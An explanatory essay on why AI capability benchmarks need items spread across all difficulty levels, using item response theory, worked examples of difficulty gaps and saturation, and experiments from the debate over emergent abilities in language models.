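# Why capability tests need items at every level of difficulty, and what gaps cost

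## What a difficulty ladder is and what it is for

A difficulty ladder is a set of test questions spaced so closely in difficulty that any real gain in ability changes some of the results. The idea comes from educational testing. It matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because developers, forecasters and governments use test scores to judge how fast AI systems are improving, and a test without a ladder can show no change even after a large improvement.

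Suppose a student takes the same twenty-question mathematics test at fifteen and again at twenty-one. Ten questions are arithmetic problems such as 17 × 6, and ten are conjectures that no mathematician has proved. At fifteen, she is learning school algebra and scores 50% by getting the arithmetic right. By twenty-one, she has finished a university course in mathematical analysis and can write proofs she could not have followed at fifteen, but she still scores 50% because the test has no questions of intermediate difficulty.

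Suppose the test also had ten questions of intermediate difficulty, such as factorising a quadratic, differentiating a product, proving a formula by induction, or showing that a bounded increasing sequence converges. She solves two of these at fifteen and nine at twenty-one. The same learning that left her score unchanged on the original test now raises it from 12 to 19 out of thirty, or from 40% to 63%.

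Livingston (2020), in *Basic Concepts of Item Response Theory*, defines an item as a question, problem or task that a test puts to a test-taker. This broad definition is useful for AI, where one item may be a multiple-choice question and another a fault to repair in a large piece of software. A benchmark is a fixed set of items that researchers use to score AI systems, usually by the share solved. Researchers use these scores to rank systems, but *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) points out that evaluations also help to identify systems that may need stronger safeguards.

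Ability means whatever knowledge or skill the test measures, and difficulty is an item's position on the same scale. A Council of Europe text describes the simplest version of this idea, which it credits to Guttman. People and items are points on one line, and each item is a threshold, like a rung on a ladder. Anyone below it always fails the item, and anyone above it always succeeds. Real test-takers are less consistent, since they sometimes miss easy items and occasionally solve hard ones. Item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that estimate ability and difficulty together from which people solved which items, therefore replaces the sharp threshold with a chance of success that rises gradually with ability. In the simplest IRT model, an item's difficulty is the ability at which that chance is one half.

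Scores always depend on which tasks the test-maker selected, while ability does not, a point Hambleton and Jones stress in a teaching module that compares IRT with older test theory. The fifteen-year-old, for example, scores 50% on one test and 40% on the other with the same knowledge.

All this assumes that a single number describes a test-taker well enough. Livingston concedes that many real tests break this assumption, such as a history test with separate groups of items on government, technology and the arts, but he thinks IRT can still work when a test comes close to meeting it. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) objects that researchers usually derive scales for AI from a population of models, which changes as quickly as AI does. It proposes anchoring the scales to the demands of the items and to human results instead.

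The empty stretch between the sums and the conjectures is a difficulty gap. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) call it a coverage gap in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, and point out that a system can improve substantially inside one while its score barely changes. A test like the student's, with a cluster of easy items, a cluster of very hard ones and little in between, is called bimodal.

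A test-taker is at the floor of a test when she fails nearly every item, and at the ceiling when she solves nearly every item. In both cases her score gives little information about her ability. For example, a preschool child who takes an adult intelligence test will score near the minimum whether she is ahead of her age or behind it. The student's 50% has the same problem even though it is a mid-range score, because it averages a ceiling score on the ten sums and a floor score on the ten conjectures.

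A test-taker who keeps improving steadily well past the point where the student stopped would still score 50% until the conjectures came within reach. If the conjectures are all about equally hard, the score would then climb to 100% over a short period. On a chart, this would look like years without progress followed by a breakthrough.

### Three uses of a score

Where the rungs need to be depends on how the score will be used. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) blames much of the confusion about benchmarks on people treating different objectives as interchangeable. *Eval Factsheets* (2025), a proposal for documenting evaluations, notes that one evaluation often serves several purposes with conflicting design priorities. Choosing the spread of difficulties requires distinguishing between ranking test-takers, tracking progress over time, and deciding whether a test-taker has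 crossed a threshold.

A ranking needs items on which the contenders get different results, because an item that all of them solve or all of them fail doesn't change their order. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) applies this to AI benchmarks, where an item separates the leading systems best when its difficulty is close to their ability. The natural design for a ranking is what *The Basics of Item Response Theory* (Baker, 2001) calls a peaked test, with items clustered around the abilities that most test-takers have. A gap in difficulty near the contenders' abilities makes them tie or leaves their order to luck, while a gap elsewhere doesn't affect the ranking. Sun and colleagues describe a milder version of this problem, in which two systems do equally well on easy questions but differ a good deal on hard ones, so a benchmark made mostly of easy questions gives them nearly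 equal scores.

Even a good ranking shows only how systems compare with one another at one time. The top system one year may be far weaker than the top system the next. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) add in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* that an evaluation can rank complete systems reliably without reliably ranking the models inside them or giving trustworthy absolute scores.

A test meant to track progress needs items across the whole range of difficulty that systems may pass through, with some in reserve above it, because the tester does not know in advance where the next system will score or how much it will improve on the last. Baker advises spreading the difficulties of what he calls broad-ranged tests evenly and as widely as practical, though he acknowledges that this gives low precision at any one level. AI developers watch benchmark scores while a model is still in training, and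 Sun and colleagues warn that a developer could abandon a promising run because its gains fell in a range where the benchmark had no items.

This is the use that requires a full ladder. It also requires a fixed scale. A tester who swaps in new items between one system and the next must be able to place the old and new items on the same scale, or the two scores are not comparable.

Threshold decisions need nearly the opposite design. Baker gives the example of a test to identify pupils who need remedial teaching. The difficulty of its items should be as close as possible to the cut-off, since nobody needs to know how far above it a pupil is. AI developers make the same type of decision when they tie safeguards to levels of dangerous capability.

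A threshold test can serve its purpose very well and still be useless for following progress. Because its items all sit at one level of difficulty, the score stays near zero while a system approaches that level and then rises steeply, as the designer intended. Someone who plots the scores of successive systems and takes the flat part for a lack of progress is misreading the test. The ten conjectures in the student's test are in effect a threshold test with the threshold set extremely high.

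Threshold tests can also have items at the wrong difficulty. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes an evaluation of AI-run influence campaigns, on which a version of the model without safeguards scored within the range that the company associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the evaluation used simulated people as targets and appeared to be saturated. If the hardest items on a test lie below the threshold, even a perfect score cannot show whether the system has reached it.

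### Gaps and saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the leading systems score at or near its ceiling, which means it lacks items that are too hard for them. A gap is a lack of items in the middle of the difficulty range.

Saturated benchmarks are common. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the Claude models that Anthropic released in June 2026, lists scores of 94% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that Anthropic considers saturated, and 99.8% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Three Claude models scored 34%, 43% and 55% on RiemannBench, which covers research topics in mathematics, so that benchmark could still be used to measure improvement. Computer security benchmarks had become saturated some months earlier. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critical essay on Anthropic's report about Claude Opus 4.6, quotes the company's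 admission that "we can no longer use current benchmarks to track capability progression" in that field.

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated only when the top systems are statistically indistinguishable and also close to the highest score that seems attainable. If the top systems are indistinguishable but not close to that score, the benchmark is stagnant. If the leading AI systems all solved the sums and failed the conjectures, as the student did, the benchmark would be stagnant but not saturated.

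One study found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 language-model benchmarks. But its saturation index measures how closely the top five scores bunch together, and the study acknowledges that this can also happen at low scores. Some of the 29 may therefore have plenty of unsolved items but none that today's systems are close to solving.

A benchmark that has run out of hard items is easier to spot than one with a gap in difficulty. When scores are all above 95%, the benchmark clearly has little room left to measure improvement. Scores around 50% can suggest that it will be useful for years, even if the remaining items are all far too hard for the models being tested. The average doesn't show this gap, so finding it requires looking at the results item by item.

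Saturation and gaps also need different fixes. Adding harder items fixes saturation but does not fill a gap, and it creates a new gap if the items are too far above the level of current systems. Saturation is also not always a fault. Akhtar and colleagues call it neutral, because systems that reach the ceiling of a well-made benchmark may have mastered the task. A flat score across a gap, however, does not show whether a system has stopped improving or is halfway across.

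A bimodal benchmark, with one cluster of easy items and one of hard items, can also go from stagnant to saturated with almost no warning. Once the leading systems begin to solve the hard items, they soon solve most of them, and scores that had been stuck at 50% rise to near the maximum. Users miss the period of gradual improvement when the scores would have been most informative.

### How benchmarks come to have gaps

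Hardly anyone builds a bimodal test on purpose. Many gaps come from using whatever exam is available. The popular benchmarks that Sun and colleagues examined include papers from the AMC and the AIME, two American mathematics competitions for school students, and from the Gaokao, China's university entrance examination. These exams are attractive because experts wrote the questions, the answers are known, and human results exist for comparison. But the examiners chose the difficulties to sort a particular group of teenagers, and had no reason to cover every level at which a machine might perform. An AIME benchmark for one year also has only thirty items, and thirty items scattered across a difficulty scale will leave some wide gaps by chance alone. Pooling several exams gives a wider range, but unless somebody checks, the hardest question on one paper may be much easier than the easiest on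 the next, leaving a gap between them.

Other gaps come from choosing items because current systems fail them. When leading models began to do too well on existing benchmarks, researchers built harder ones, including MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam. The simplest way to guarantee a hard benchmark is to try each candidate item on the best available systems and discard whatever they solve. But this filter doesn't control how far beyond those systems the remaining items are. It keeps both an item that the next model will solve and one that will go unsolved for a decade, because current systems get both wrong. If a designer then adds the remaining items to an older set that every system solves, the result may resemble the student's test.

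Cost may push in the same direction. Esposito and Zhang argue that difficult items become steeply more expensive to write as AI improves, because few experts can write a problem that is beyond the leading systems and still has a verifiable answer. With money for only a few such items, a designer will be tempted to make every one as hard as possible so that the benchmark lasts. That leaves out the items just beyond the current systems' ability, where the next improvement would have shown.

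Early signs suggest that this is not rare in practice. *STEM* (2025), which proposes a more efficient way to compare language models, found that item difficulties in six benchmarks tended towards the extremes. It treats both very easy and very difficult items as uninformative for telling models apart.

### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence bear on how much gaps matter, and they have different weaknesses. Item response theory can show what must happen to a score when the middle items are missing, if its assumptions hold, but not whether real benchmarks are missing those items. Experimenters can score the same systems coarsely and finely to check whether a sudden jump persists under the finer scoring, although a jump that disappears in one task may be real in another. Auditors can count the gaps in existing benchmarks item by item, but any error in the difficulty estimates carries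 over to their counts. Mathematics competitions, including the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and chess ratings offer decades of experience with graded problems and opponents. Because they were developed for humans, their lessons may apply only partly to AI. The record of frontier AI evaluations is the most direct evidence of how gaps have harmed the people who relied on scores. It is also the hardest to interpret, because a forecast or a safety decision can go wrong for many reasons besides a badly spaced test.

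## What item response theory predicts about gaps

How much a difficulty gap hides depends on how quickly a test-taker's chance of success falls as the items get harder. In the simplest IRT model this chance depends only on the test-taker's ability, θ, and the item's difficulty, b:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

When θ and b are equal, P is one half. A test-taker solves 73% of the items one unit below her ability, 88% of those two units below it and 99.3% of those five units below it. For items the same distances above her ability, the figures are 27%, 12% and 0.7%. Psychometricians call the unit a logit, and each logit multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7. (Elo ratings in chess come from a close relative of this formula, with opponents in the place of items.)

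The Danish statistician Georg Rasch published the model in 1960. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Item Response Theory*, credit Allan Birnbaum with two refinements that are still in wide use, discrimination (a) and guessing (c):

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Discrimination, *a*, is how steeply the probability of success rises with ability. When *a* is very large, the curve is close to the sharp threshold of Guttman's model. The guessing parameter, *c*, matters mostly for multiple-choice items. On a question with four options, *c* is about 0.25, so a test-taker whose ability equals the item's difficulty succeeds about 62.5% of the time. All these models assume that, among test-takers of the same ability, success on one item doesn't make success on another more likely.

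### Information and the standard error

Suppose a tester wants to work backwards from a score to an ability. In the one-parameter model, a small rise in ability increases the chance of success on an item at the rate P(1 − P), which is the slope of the curve. The variance of the result on that item, which comes from luck, is also P(1 − P). Add this quantity up over all the items and call the total I. A small change in ability then moves the expected score by I times the change, while luck moves the score by about √I. Dividing the luck by the slope gives the typical error in the estimated ability:

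standard error = √I / I = 1/√I

The information in a test, I, is the sum of P(1 − P) over its items, where P is the test-taker's chance of answering each item correctly. An item contributes the most, 0.25, when that chance is one half. The contribution falls to 0.20 for an item one logit away from the test-taker's ability, 0.10 at two logits, 0.045 at three and 0.0066 at five. It would therefore take about 38 items five logits away to match one item at the test-taker's level. An item that is too easy adds as little information as one that is too hard by the same distance.

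With discrimination (a) in the model, an item's information is a²P(1 − P), which peaks at a²/4. An item with a = 2 gives four times as much information as a standard item when its difficulty matches the test-taker's ability, but less than a thirtieth as much when the two are five logits apart. Gaps in difficulty therefore matter more when items are more discriminating. Guessing also reduces information, mainly from items that are too hard. If c, the chance of guessing correctly, is 0.25, an item five logits too hard gives only about a fiftieth of the already small amount of information it would give without guessing, because nearly all the correct answers are lucky guesses.

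Different items become useful as a system improves. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) simulated a training run in which ability rose from −7 to +7 over 50 checkpoints. They calculated the information in each item of HellaSwag, a benchmark of commonsense reasoning. The most informative items were very easy ones at the start of the run and very difficult ones at the end.

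### Two tests of a hundred items

Test A has 50 items at difficulty −5 and 50 at +5. Test B has 100 items spaced evenly across the same range, at −4.95, −4.85 and so on up to 4.95.

A system with ability −1 has a 98.2% chance of passing each easy item on Test A and a 0.25% chance of passing each hard one, so its expected score is 49.2. At ability +1, the chances are 99.75% and 1.8%, and the expected score is 50.8. The two-logit gain in ability raises the expected score by 1.6 points. On Test B, the same gain raises it by 19.7 points, from 40.2 to 59.8.

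Random variation could easily hide the change on Test A. The rise of 1.6 points is only about 1.1 times the random variation in the difference between two scores, whereas the rise on Test B is about 4.4 times the variation. At ability 0, Test A provides 0.66 units of information and Test B provides 9.87, which gives standard errors of about 1.23 and 0.32. On Test A, a 95% interval around an ability of 0 would run from −2.4 to +2.4, so its scores can hardly separate a system at −1 from one at +1.

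If a developer releases a new system every year and each is two logits better than the last, the expected results are as follows.

| Ability | Test A: score | Change | Standard error | Test B: score | Change | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 49.2 | | 1.00 | 40.2 | | 0.32 |
| 1 | 50.8 | +1.6 | 1.00 | 59.8 | +19.7 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 55.9 | +5.2 | 0.44 | 78.7 | +18.9 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 75.0 | +19.1 | 0.28 | 93.1 | +14.3 | 0.45 |
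| 7 | 94.0 | +19.0 | 0.44 | 98.7 | +5.7 | 0.92 |

Someone who saw only Test A would report a year of stagnation, then a modest gain, then a breakthrough, although the system improved by the same amount each year. Test B also distorts progress near the top of its range, where it runs out of harder items and the score gains shrink. At ability 5, Test A is more precise than Test B because half of Test A's items are at exactly that level.

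These figures depend on the slope of the curves. If every item had a discrimination of 2, the rise from −1 to +1 would add only 0.03 points on Test A, and the rise from 3 to 5 would add 24. With a discrimination of 0.5, the rise from −1 to +1 would add 7 points. To predict how flat the flat stretch will look, a tester therefore needs to know the items' discriminations as well as their difficulties.

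### Items that nobody solves

This section has so far treated item difficulties as known. In practice, testers estimate them from the same table of results they use to estimate abilities, and that table contains very little evidence about the hardest items.

If every system fails an item, the item's best-fitting difficulty is infinite. A difficulty of 10 fits the failures better than 5, and 100 fits better still, because each increase brings the predicted chance of failure closer to 1. Magnano, Tannoia and Andrà similarly note in *A priori reliability of tests with cut score* that neither a zero score nor a perfect one corresponds to a finite ability for a test-taker.

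The estimated difficulties of a whole cluster of hard items can drift upward like this, even if some systems solve some of them. This happens when every system that has solved at least one hard item has also solved all the easy ones. Suppose the hard items move up the scale, along with the systems that have solved any of them. Those systems keep the same chances on the hard items and get higher chances on the easy ones, which they solved. The remaining systems keep the same chances on the easy items and get lower chances on the hard ones, which they failed. The fit improves however far the cluster moves, so the results put no upper limit on the width of the gap. To measure the gap, a tester needs at least one system that fails an easy item and solves a hard one. Fischer and Haberman worked out the exact conditions for finite and unique estimates in the 1970s, according to *Maximum likelihood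 estimation in the sparse Rasch model* (2025).

Linacre's *Extreme scores* explains that his program Winsteps drops items with extreme scores while it estimates everything else. If this leaves other items or people with extreme scores, it drops those too, and when the results follow Guttman's pattern perfectly, nothing remains to estimate. Otherwise it puts the dropped items back with finite values that depend on a small adjustment to their scores. Winsteps' *Xtreme*, a manual page for a related program, gives the standard adjustment as 0.3 of a score point. Wright's *Estimating Rasch Measures for Extreme Scores* (1998) suggests, as a rule of thumb, placing an extreme score at least one logit beyond the nearest score that is not extreme, and justifying any distance over 1.2 logits. These conventions are harmless in a school test where one pupil gets everything right, but in an AI benchmark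 they would give the same difficulty to a problem that next year's systems will solve and one that will stay unsolved for decades.

The other common approach is Bayesian. Before seeing any results, the analyst makes an assumption, called a prior, about which difficulties are plausible. The prior keeps the estimate finite, but the estimate then depends on the prior chosen. Suppose a system of known ability 2 fails an item in all 32 attempts. If the prior is a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the most probable difficulty is about 4.0. With a standard deviation of 2, it is about 5.2. Changing the prior alone has increased the gap between the system's ability and the item's difficulty from 2.0 to 3.2 logits.

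*An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) reports a similar effect in human test data. For the 30% of examinees with perfect scores, three estimation methods gave ability estimates that differed by a third of the scale. For one very easy item, the estimated chance of success at the lowest abilities rose from 0.32 to 0.82 when the analyst flattened the prior.

An item can also go unsolved because it is defective. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a model with a fourth parameter, feasibility, which is the highest chance of success that even a very able system can have on an item. An item with a wrong answer key has a feasibility near zero. But if every system fails an item, only a person who checks it can tell whether it is defective or extremely hard, because the results are the same in both cases.

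### A benchmark as a distribution over difficulty

Sun and colleagues analyse gaps without assuming a particular curve relating success to difficulty. They assign each item a difficulty between 0 and 1 and treat the benchmark as a distribution over these difficulties, with equal weight on each item. A system has an expected success rate at each difficulty, and its score is the average of this rate over the items' difficulties. They prove three theorems about this set-up.

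The mismatch theorem compares the benchmark with a target distribution, the mix of difficulties that the user cares about. The mismatch, W, is the smallest average distance the items would have to move along the difficulty scale to match the target. L is the fastest rate at which one system's lead over another changes along that scale. The lead on the benchmark and the lead on the target differ by at most L × W, so the benchmark ranks the two systems in the right order whenever the lead on the target is larger than L × W.

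For Test A with an even spread as the target, W is 0.25, because each half of the items would have to spread out over half of the scale. For systems of ability −1 and +1, L is about 1.65, so the theorem allows a distortion of up to 41 percentage points. The actual distortion is 18 points, since the lead is 19.7 points on an even spread and 1.6 on Test A. The bound holds but is loose, and it does not guarantee here that Test A will rank the systems correctly.

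This example doesn't need the theorem's guarantee, because under the one-parameter model the abler system has a better chance on every item and so a higher expected score on any test. Only luck can reverse the order. The theorem guards against reversals that occur when two systems' strengths cross, with one better on easy items and the other on hard ones. Repeating the runs won't prevent these reversals. Sun and colleagues extend the bound to cover luck by adding a term that shrinks as the number of runs grows, while L × W stays the same.

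Their theorem about the even spread applies when users have no particular mix of difficulties in mind. Suppose one system leads another by 20 points on average across the scale, but nobody knows at which difficulties. If the items are unevenly distributed, more of the lead could fall where they are sparse, and the benchmark would show less than 20 points. On Test A, the entire lead could fall in the middle and go undetected. Only an even spread shows the full 20 points wherever the lead is. Sun and colleagues present it as a neutral default and do not claim that it suits every purpose.

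This neutrality is relative to the scale. Items spaced evenly in logits will usually be spaced unevenly in other measures, such as the time a human expert needs, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer one scale to another. The theorem also takes the two ends of the scale as given. Sun and colleagues put the easiest item at 0 and the hardest at 1, so their calculations cannot show a gap at the top of a benchmark that lacks hard items. If nobody has solved the hardest item, its position depends on the prior, and so does every other gap's share of the scale. With the easiest item at −2, moving the hardest from 4.0 to 5.2 shrinks a one-logit gap from 17% of the scale to 14%.

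### Is the largest gap a detection limit?

The third theorem is the strongest. Suppose a system improves by at least some fixed amount over an interval of difficulty of width w, and a tester runs the old and new versions on every item as often as she likes. She wants to detect any such improvement while raising a false alarm no more than, say, 5% of the time. If w is no larger than the benchmark's largest gap, then in the worst case she will detect the improvement 5% of the time, the same as if she ignored the results and raised the alarm at random. If w is larger than that gap, her chance of detecting the improvement approaches 100% as the number of runs grows.

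To prove the negative half, Sun and colleagues take a system with the same success rate at every difficulty and raise this rate only inside the gap. The test has no items there, so both versions produce the same results, and no statistical method can tell them apart. For the positive half, they note that an interval wider than the largest gap must contain at least one item, so the tester can look for the item with the biggest improvement.

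The average score may barely change when a model improves in this interval. If the interval contained only one item in a hundred, a 50-percentage-point improvement on that item would raise the average by half a point. By the bounds in the proof, about 160 runs of every item would be enough to detect it with 95% confidence. So even a benchmark that passes this test may be a poor measure for anyone who runs it once and looks only at the total.

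The negative half of the theorem describes a worst case that never occurs under the one-parameter model. In that model, any gain in ability raises the chance of success on every item, including those on either side of a gap. Test A's gap covers the entire scale, so by the theorem no local improvement is guaranteed to show, however often the tester repeats the test. But if the one-parameter model is right, the gain from −1 to +1 raises the expected score by 1.6 points, and the tester can confirm it by running the test more often. About 17 runs of Test A would detect this gain as reliably as one run of Test B, provided that each attempt at an item is independent of the others.

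The proof uses an odd system, one with the same success rate on the easiest and hardest items, but the theorem's lesson holds if we assume only that success never rises with difficulty. For example, a system may succeed 99% of the time just below the gap in Test A and 1% of the time just above it. Its success rate within the gap could be anywhere from 1% to 99%, and its results on the test items would be the same. Whenever success drops by a large amount across a gap, a system can therefore improve within the gap without any change in its test results.

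Under the one-parameter model too, gains are largest on items close to the test-taker's ability, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. When ability rises from −1 to +1, the chance of success goes up by 46 percentage points on an item of difficulty 0, by 22 points at difficulty 2, by 10 at difficulty 3 and by 1.6 at difficulty 5. Both views therefore imply that a very wide gap will hide most of an improvement, but they differ over whether items at the edges of the gap will show any of it.

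Sun and colleagues assume that training often improves a model much more at some difficulties than at others, but some of their own results favour the one-parameter model. On 21 of the 25 benchmarks they surveyed, it did better on a standard criterion than a version with a separate discrimination for each item. On the other four, the more complicated version did not fit reliably. They also found that the weaker of two models did better on an item in 4% of comparisons on the 2024 AIME and 26% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Some of these reversals must be due to luck, particularly on MedQA, where each model had four attempts at an item, compared with 32 on the AIME. But the models ranged from very weak to very strong, so these rates may not apply to two versions of the same system.

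The one-parameter model is probably the better guide for successive general-purpose systems and for items within two or three logits of their ability. A system that reasons more reliably will make fewer slips on easy problems and occasionally finish a problem that was previously too long for it. The worst case is more realistic after narrow training, for example on one style of competition problem, and for items far from the system's level. The one-parameter model implies that a system five logits below an item will solve it about once in 150 attempts. That may be true of a long calculation, but a student who has just learned to differentiate will not prove an open conjecture in any number of attempts.

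The choice affects how a developer should respond to a flat score. If the gain has slightly changed results on the existing items, more runs will detect it and are often cheaper than new items. If the gain is confined to the gap, only new items will detect it.

Whether a gap is worth filling depends partly on its width in logits, which a scale from 0 to 1 doesn't show. Removing the ten items of Test B between −0.5 and +0.5 leaves a gap of a tenth of the scale, the size at which Sun and colleagues mark a gap as large. Under the one-parameter model, the standard error at ability 0 rises only from 0.32 to 0.37, because the chance of answering the neighbouring items correctly still rises with ability. Removing everything between −2 and +2 raises the error to 0.67, about double its original value. A gap of a tenth is 0.3 logits wide on a benchmark that spans three logits and one logit wide on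 a benchmark that spans ten. Someone who trusts the one-parameter model could ignore the 0.3-logit gap, but it would matter to someone who expects gains confined to a narrow range of difficulty.

### The exception for a single cut-off

A test used for a single pass-or-fail decision should have its items at the cut-off, so spreading them evenly across difficulties is wasteful. If the cut-off is at ability 0, a hundred items of difficulty 0 provide 25 units of information there and give a standard error of 0.20, compared with 0.32 for the evenly spaced items of Test B. Forty items of difficulty 0 would be as precise at the cut-off as all hundred items in Test B.

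Birnbaum proved a version of this result in the 1960s. As Magnano and colleagues describe it, his proof assumes that the tester picks one ability that is definitely too low and another that is definitely high enough, and doesn't mind how people between them are classified. The best items have the highest possible discrimination and difficulties between those two abilities. As the two abilities converge, all the items should have the same difficulty.

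Magnano and colleagues found that moving items towards the cut-off in a short test can increase wrong decisions for some people. They took ten items with difficulties from −0.89 to 0.81 and a required ability of −0.20, which led to a pass mark of six. They then replaced the easiest and the hardest item with two of difficulty −0.20. The information at the cut-off rose from 2.36 to 2.44, but for people of ability −0.39, who ought to fail, the rate of wrong decisions also rose, from 28.4% to 30.8%. The problem arises because a pass mark has to be a whole number. On the original ten items, a person needed an ability of −0.024 to have an even chance of passing, which is noticeably higher than the required −0.20. Moving items towards the cut-off doesn't correct this error. The error is smaller in longer tests, because one more correct answer then stands for a smaller step in ability.

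The exception also weakens when a test has several cut-offs. *Applications of Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Bejar, McBride and colleagues, 1977) includes simulations by David Vale that compared fixed tests with adaptive ones, which choose each item based on the person's answers so far. A fixed test classified people just as well when there was one cut-off in the middle of the ability range, but the adaptive test did better when there was more than one. In the same volume, McBride calls the trade-off between precision at one level and coverage of many a "bandwidth–fidelity dilemma".

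AI developers can use this design only if they know where on the difficulty scale the dangerous level of capability lies. The design also gives them little idea of how far below that level a system is. With all hundred items at the cut-off, a system five logits below it would solve fewer than one item on average, and the standard error of its ability estimate would be 1.23, the same as in the middle of Test A's gap. A developer who wants some warning before a system reaches the cut-off therefore also needs easier items.

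## Experiments on whether coarse tests create false jumps

The reason the score on Test A jumps is clear without an experiment. Scores on real benchmarks also jump, but the cause is harder to find. Researchers can look for it by keeping the AI systems, and ideally their answers, fixed while changing the test or the scoring method. If the jump disappears, the original test or scoring method caused it.

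Most of these experiments come from a dispute about language models that began in 2022. The models are small or old by today's standards, so the sizes at which their scores jumped no longer matter much, but the effects of scoring still do.

### The claim that abilities emerge

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of tasks on which small models did no better than chance and large ones did much better. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On one set of arithmetic problems, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training), and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models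 with about 10 billion parameters or fewer scored no better than chance, while some with 70 to 280 billion scored clearly better.

Wei and colleagues also raised the main objection themselves. A metric that requires an exact match gives no credit for a nearly correct answer, so it can make a series of small improvements look like a leap. On six tasks from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tasks, they found that larger models gave the correct answer a higher probability even at sizes where scores were still flat. But they thought this explanation was incomplete, because scores also jumped on multiple-choice tasks, which have no long answer to get partly right.

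### Scoring the same answers differently

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested the objection with a set of experiments. They started from the fact that if a model gets each digit of an answer right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets all L digits right with probability p^L. The table applies this formula to four imaginary models, each 20 percentage points more accurate per digit than the last.

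| Chance of each digit being right | Five-digit answers fully right | Average digits right out of five | Fully right, on an equal mix of one- to five-digit answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.2% | 1.5 | 9% |
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 | 19% |
| 70% | 17% | 3.5 | 39% |
| 90% | 59% | 4.5 | 74% |

The second column looks like a sudden breakthrough and the third like steady progress, although both describe the same answers.

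Schaeffer and colleagues then tested four GPT-3 models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. When they required the whole answer to be right, performance jumped with model size on problems whose answers had four or five digits. When they instead counted the edits needed to correct the same answers, performance improved smoothly with size. With more test problems, even the smallest model scored above chance on the strict metric. A test of 100 problems can't distinguish a success rate of one in a thousand from zero, so the smaller models' apparent inability was partly due to having too few problems.

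"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also analysed published results for models that could not be queried directly. At most five of the 39 metrics in BIG-Bench showed signs of emergence, and two all-or-nothing metrics accounted for more than 92% of the jumps labelled by hand in an earlier count. The 92% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because those two metrics are among the most common in BIG-Bench and would account for many of the jumps whatever the cause. In a better test, jumps in LaMDA's multiple-choice scores disappeared when the same tasks were scored with the Brier score, which measures how far the probabilities a model gives to the options are from the right answer.

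The team also produced jumps on purpose. Small networks that compress and reconstruct images made steadily smaller errors as their size increased. But when the team counted only the images with an error below a chosen cut-off, the count rose sharply at a certain network size.

Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric. The paper argues more narrowly that some of the claimed abilities appear to be mirages, and it explicitly allows that real ones may exist.

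### Why the spread of difficulty matters here too

With all-or-nothing scoring, the total jumps when most items have about the same difficulty, as they do when every answer has five digits. The scoring alone doesn't cause the jump. Test B also marks every item right or wrong, but its total rises steadily because models need different levels of ability to solve its items. When the test includes shorter answers, as in the last column of the table, the weaker models get visible results and the final gain is smaller, even though the scoring is just as strict.

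Partial credit and a difficulty ladder can therefore both show some of the gradual improvement that a coarse test hides. Partial credit gets more information from answers the tester already has. A ladder needs extra items, but each point still represents a fully solved problem.

*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) found that a model goes through many abrupt changes during training. Most of them disappear when researchers average everything into one curve, because they happen at different times. Likewise, a smooth score on a test with items at every level of difficulty doesn't show that each skill grew gradually. This matters little for following overall progress but a lot for monitoring one particular dangerous skill.

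### Looking below the floor

In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) objected to changing the metric. Evaluators usually want to know whether a system completes the task, and they can't tell from a smoother score when the system will start to do so. Hu and colleagues therefore kept the strict criterion and gave the models many more attempts. Their method, PassUntil, samples answers to an item until one or two pass, up to about 100,000 attempts. It estimates the success rate as passes divided by attempts.

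They trained models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters. The small ones, which an ordinary test would have scored at zero, had success rates of the order of one in 100,000, and these rose steadily with size. The curve they fitted was

success rate = exp(−c × N^(−α))

where N is the number of parameters and c and α are constants for the task. Using only the models up to 1.5 billion parameters, they predicted that the largest would pass HumanEval, a set of programming problems, on 5.987% of attempts. The true figure was 5.990%. That prediction fitted each item separately. A single curve for the whole benchmark gave 6.55%, which suggests that differences in difficulty between items matter even for forecasting an average. Other predictions were less impressive. On a task of naming films from emoji, the item-by-item prediction was too high by 19%.

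These results bear on the previous section's disagreement about whether a gain in ability changes results on items far above a system's level. In the one-parameter model, a success rate of one in 100,000 means an item is about 11.5 logits above the system, and Hu and colleagues could still detect improvement at that level. This supports the model for film titles and short programs, which a weak system can occasionally get right by luck, but it is much weaker evidence for long proofs. PassUntil also doesn't work on multiple-choice items, where lucky guesses far outnumber such rare successes.

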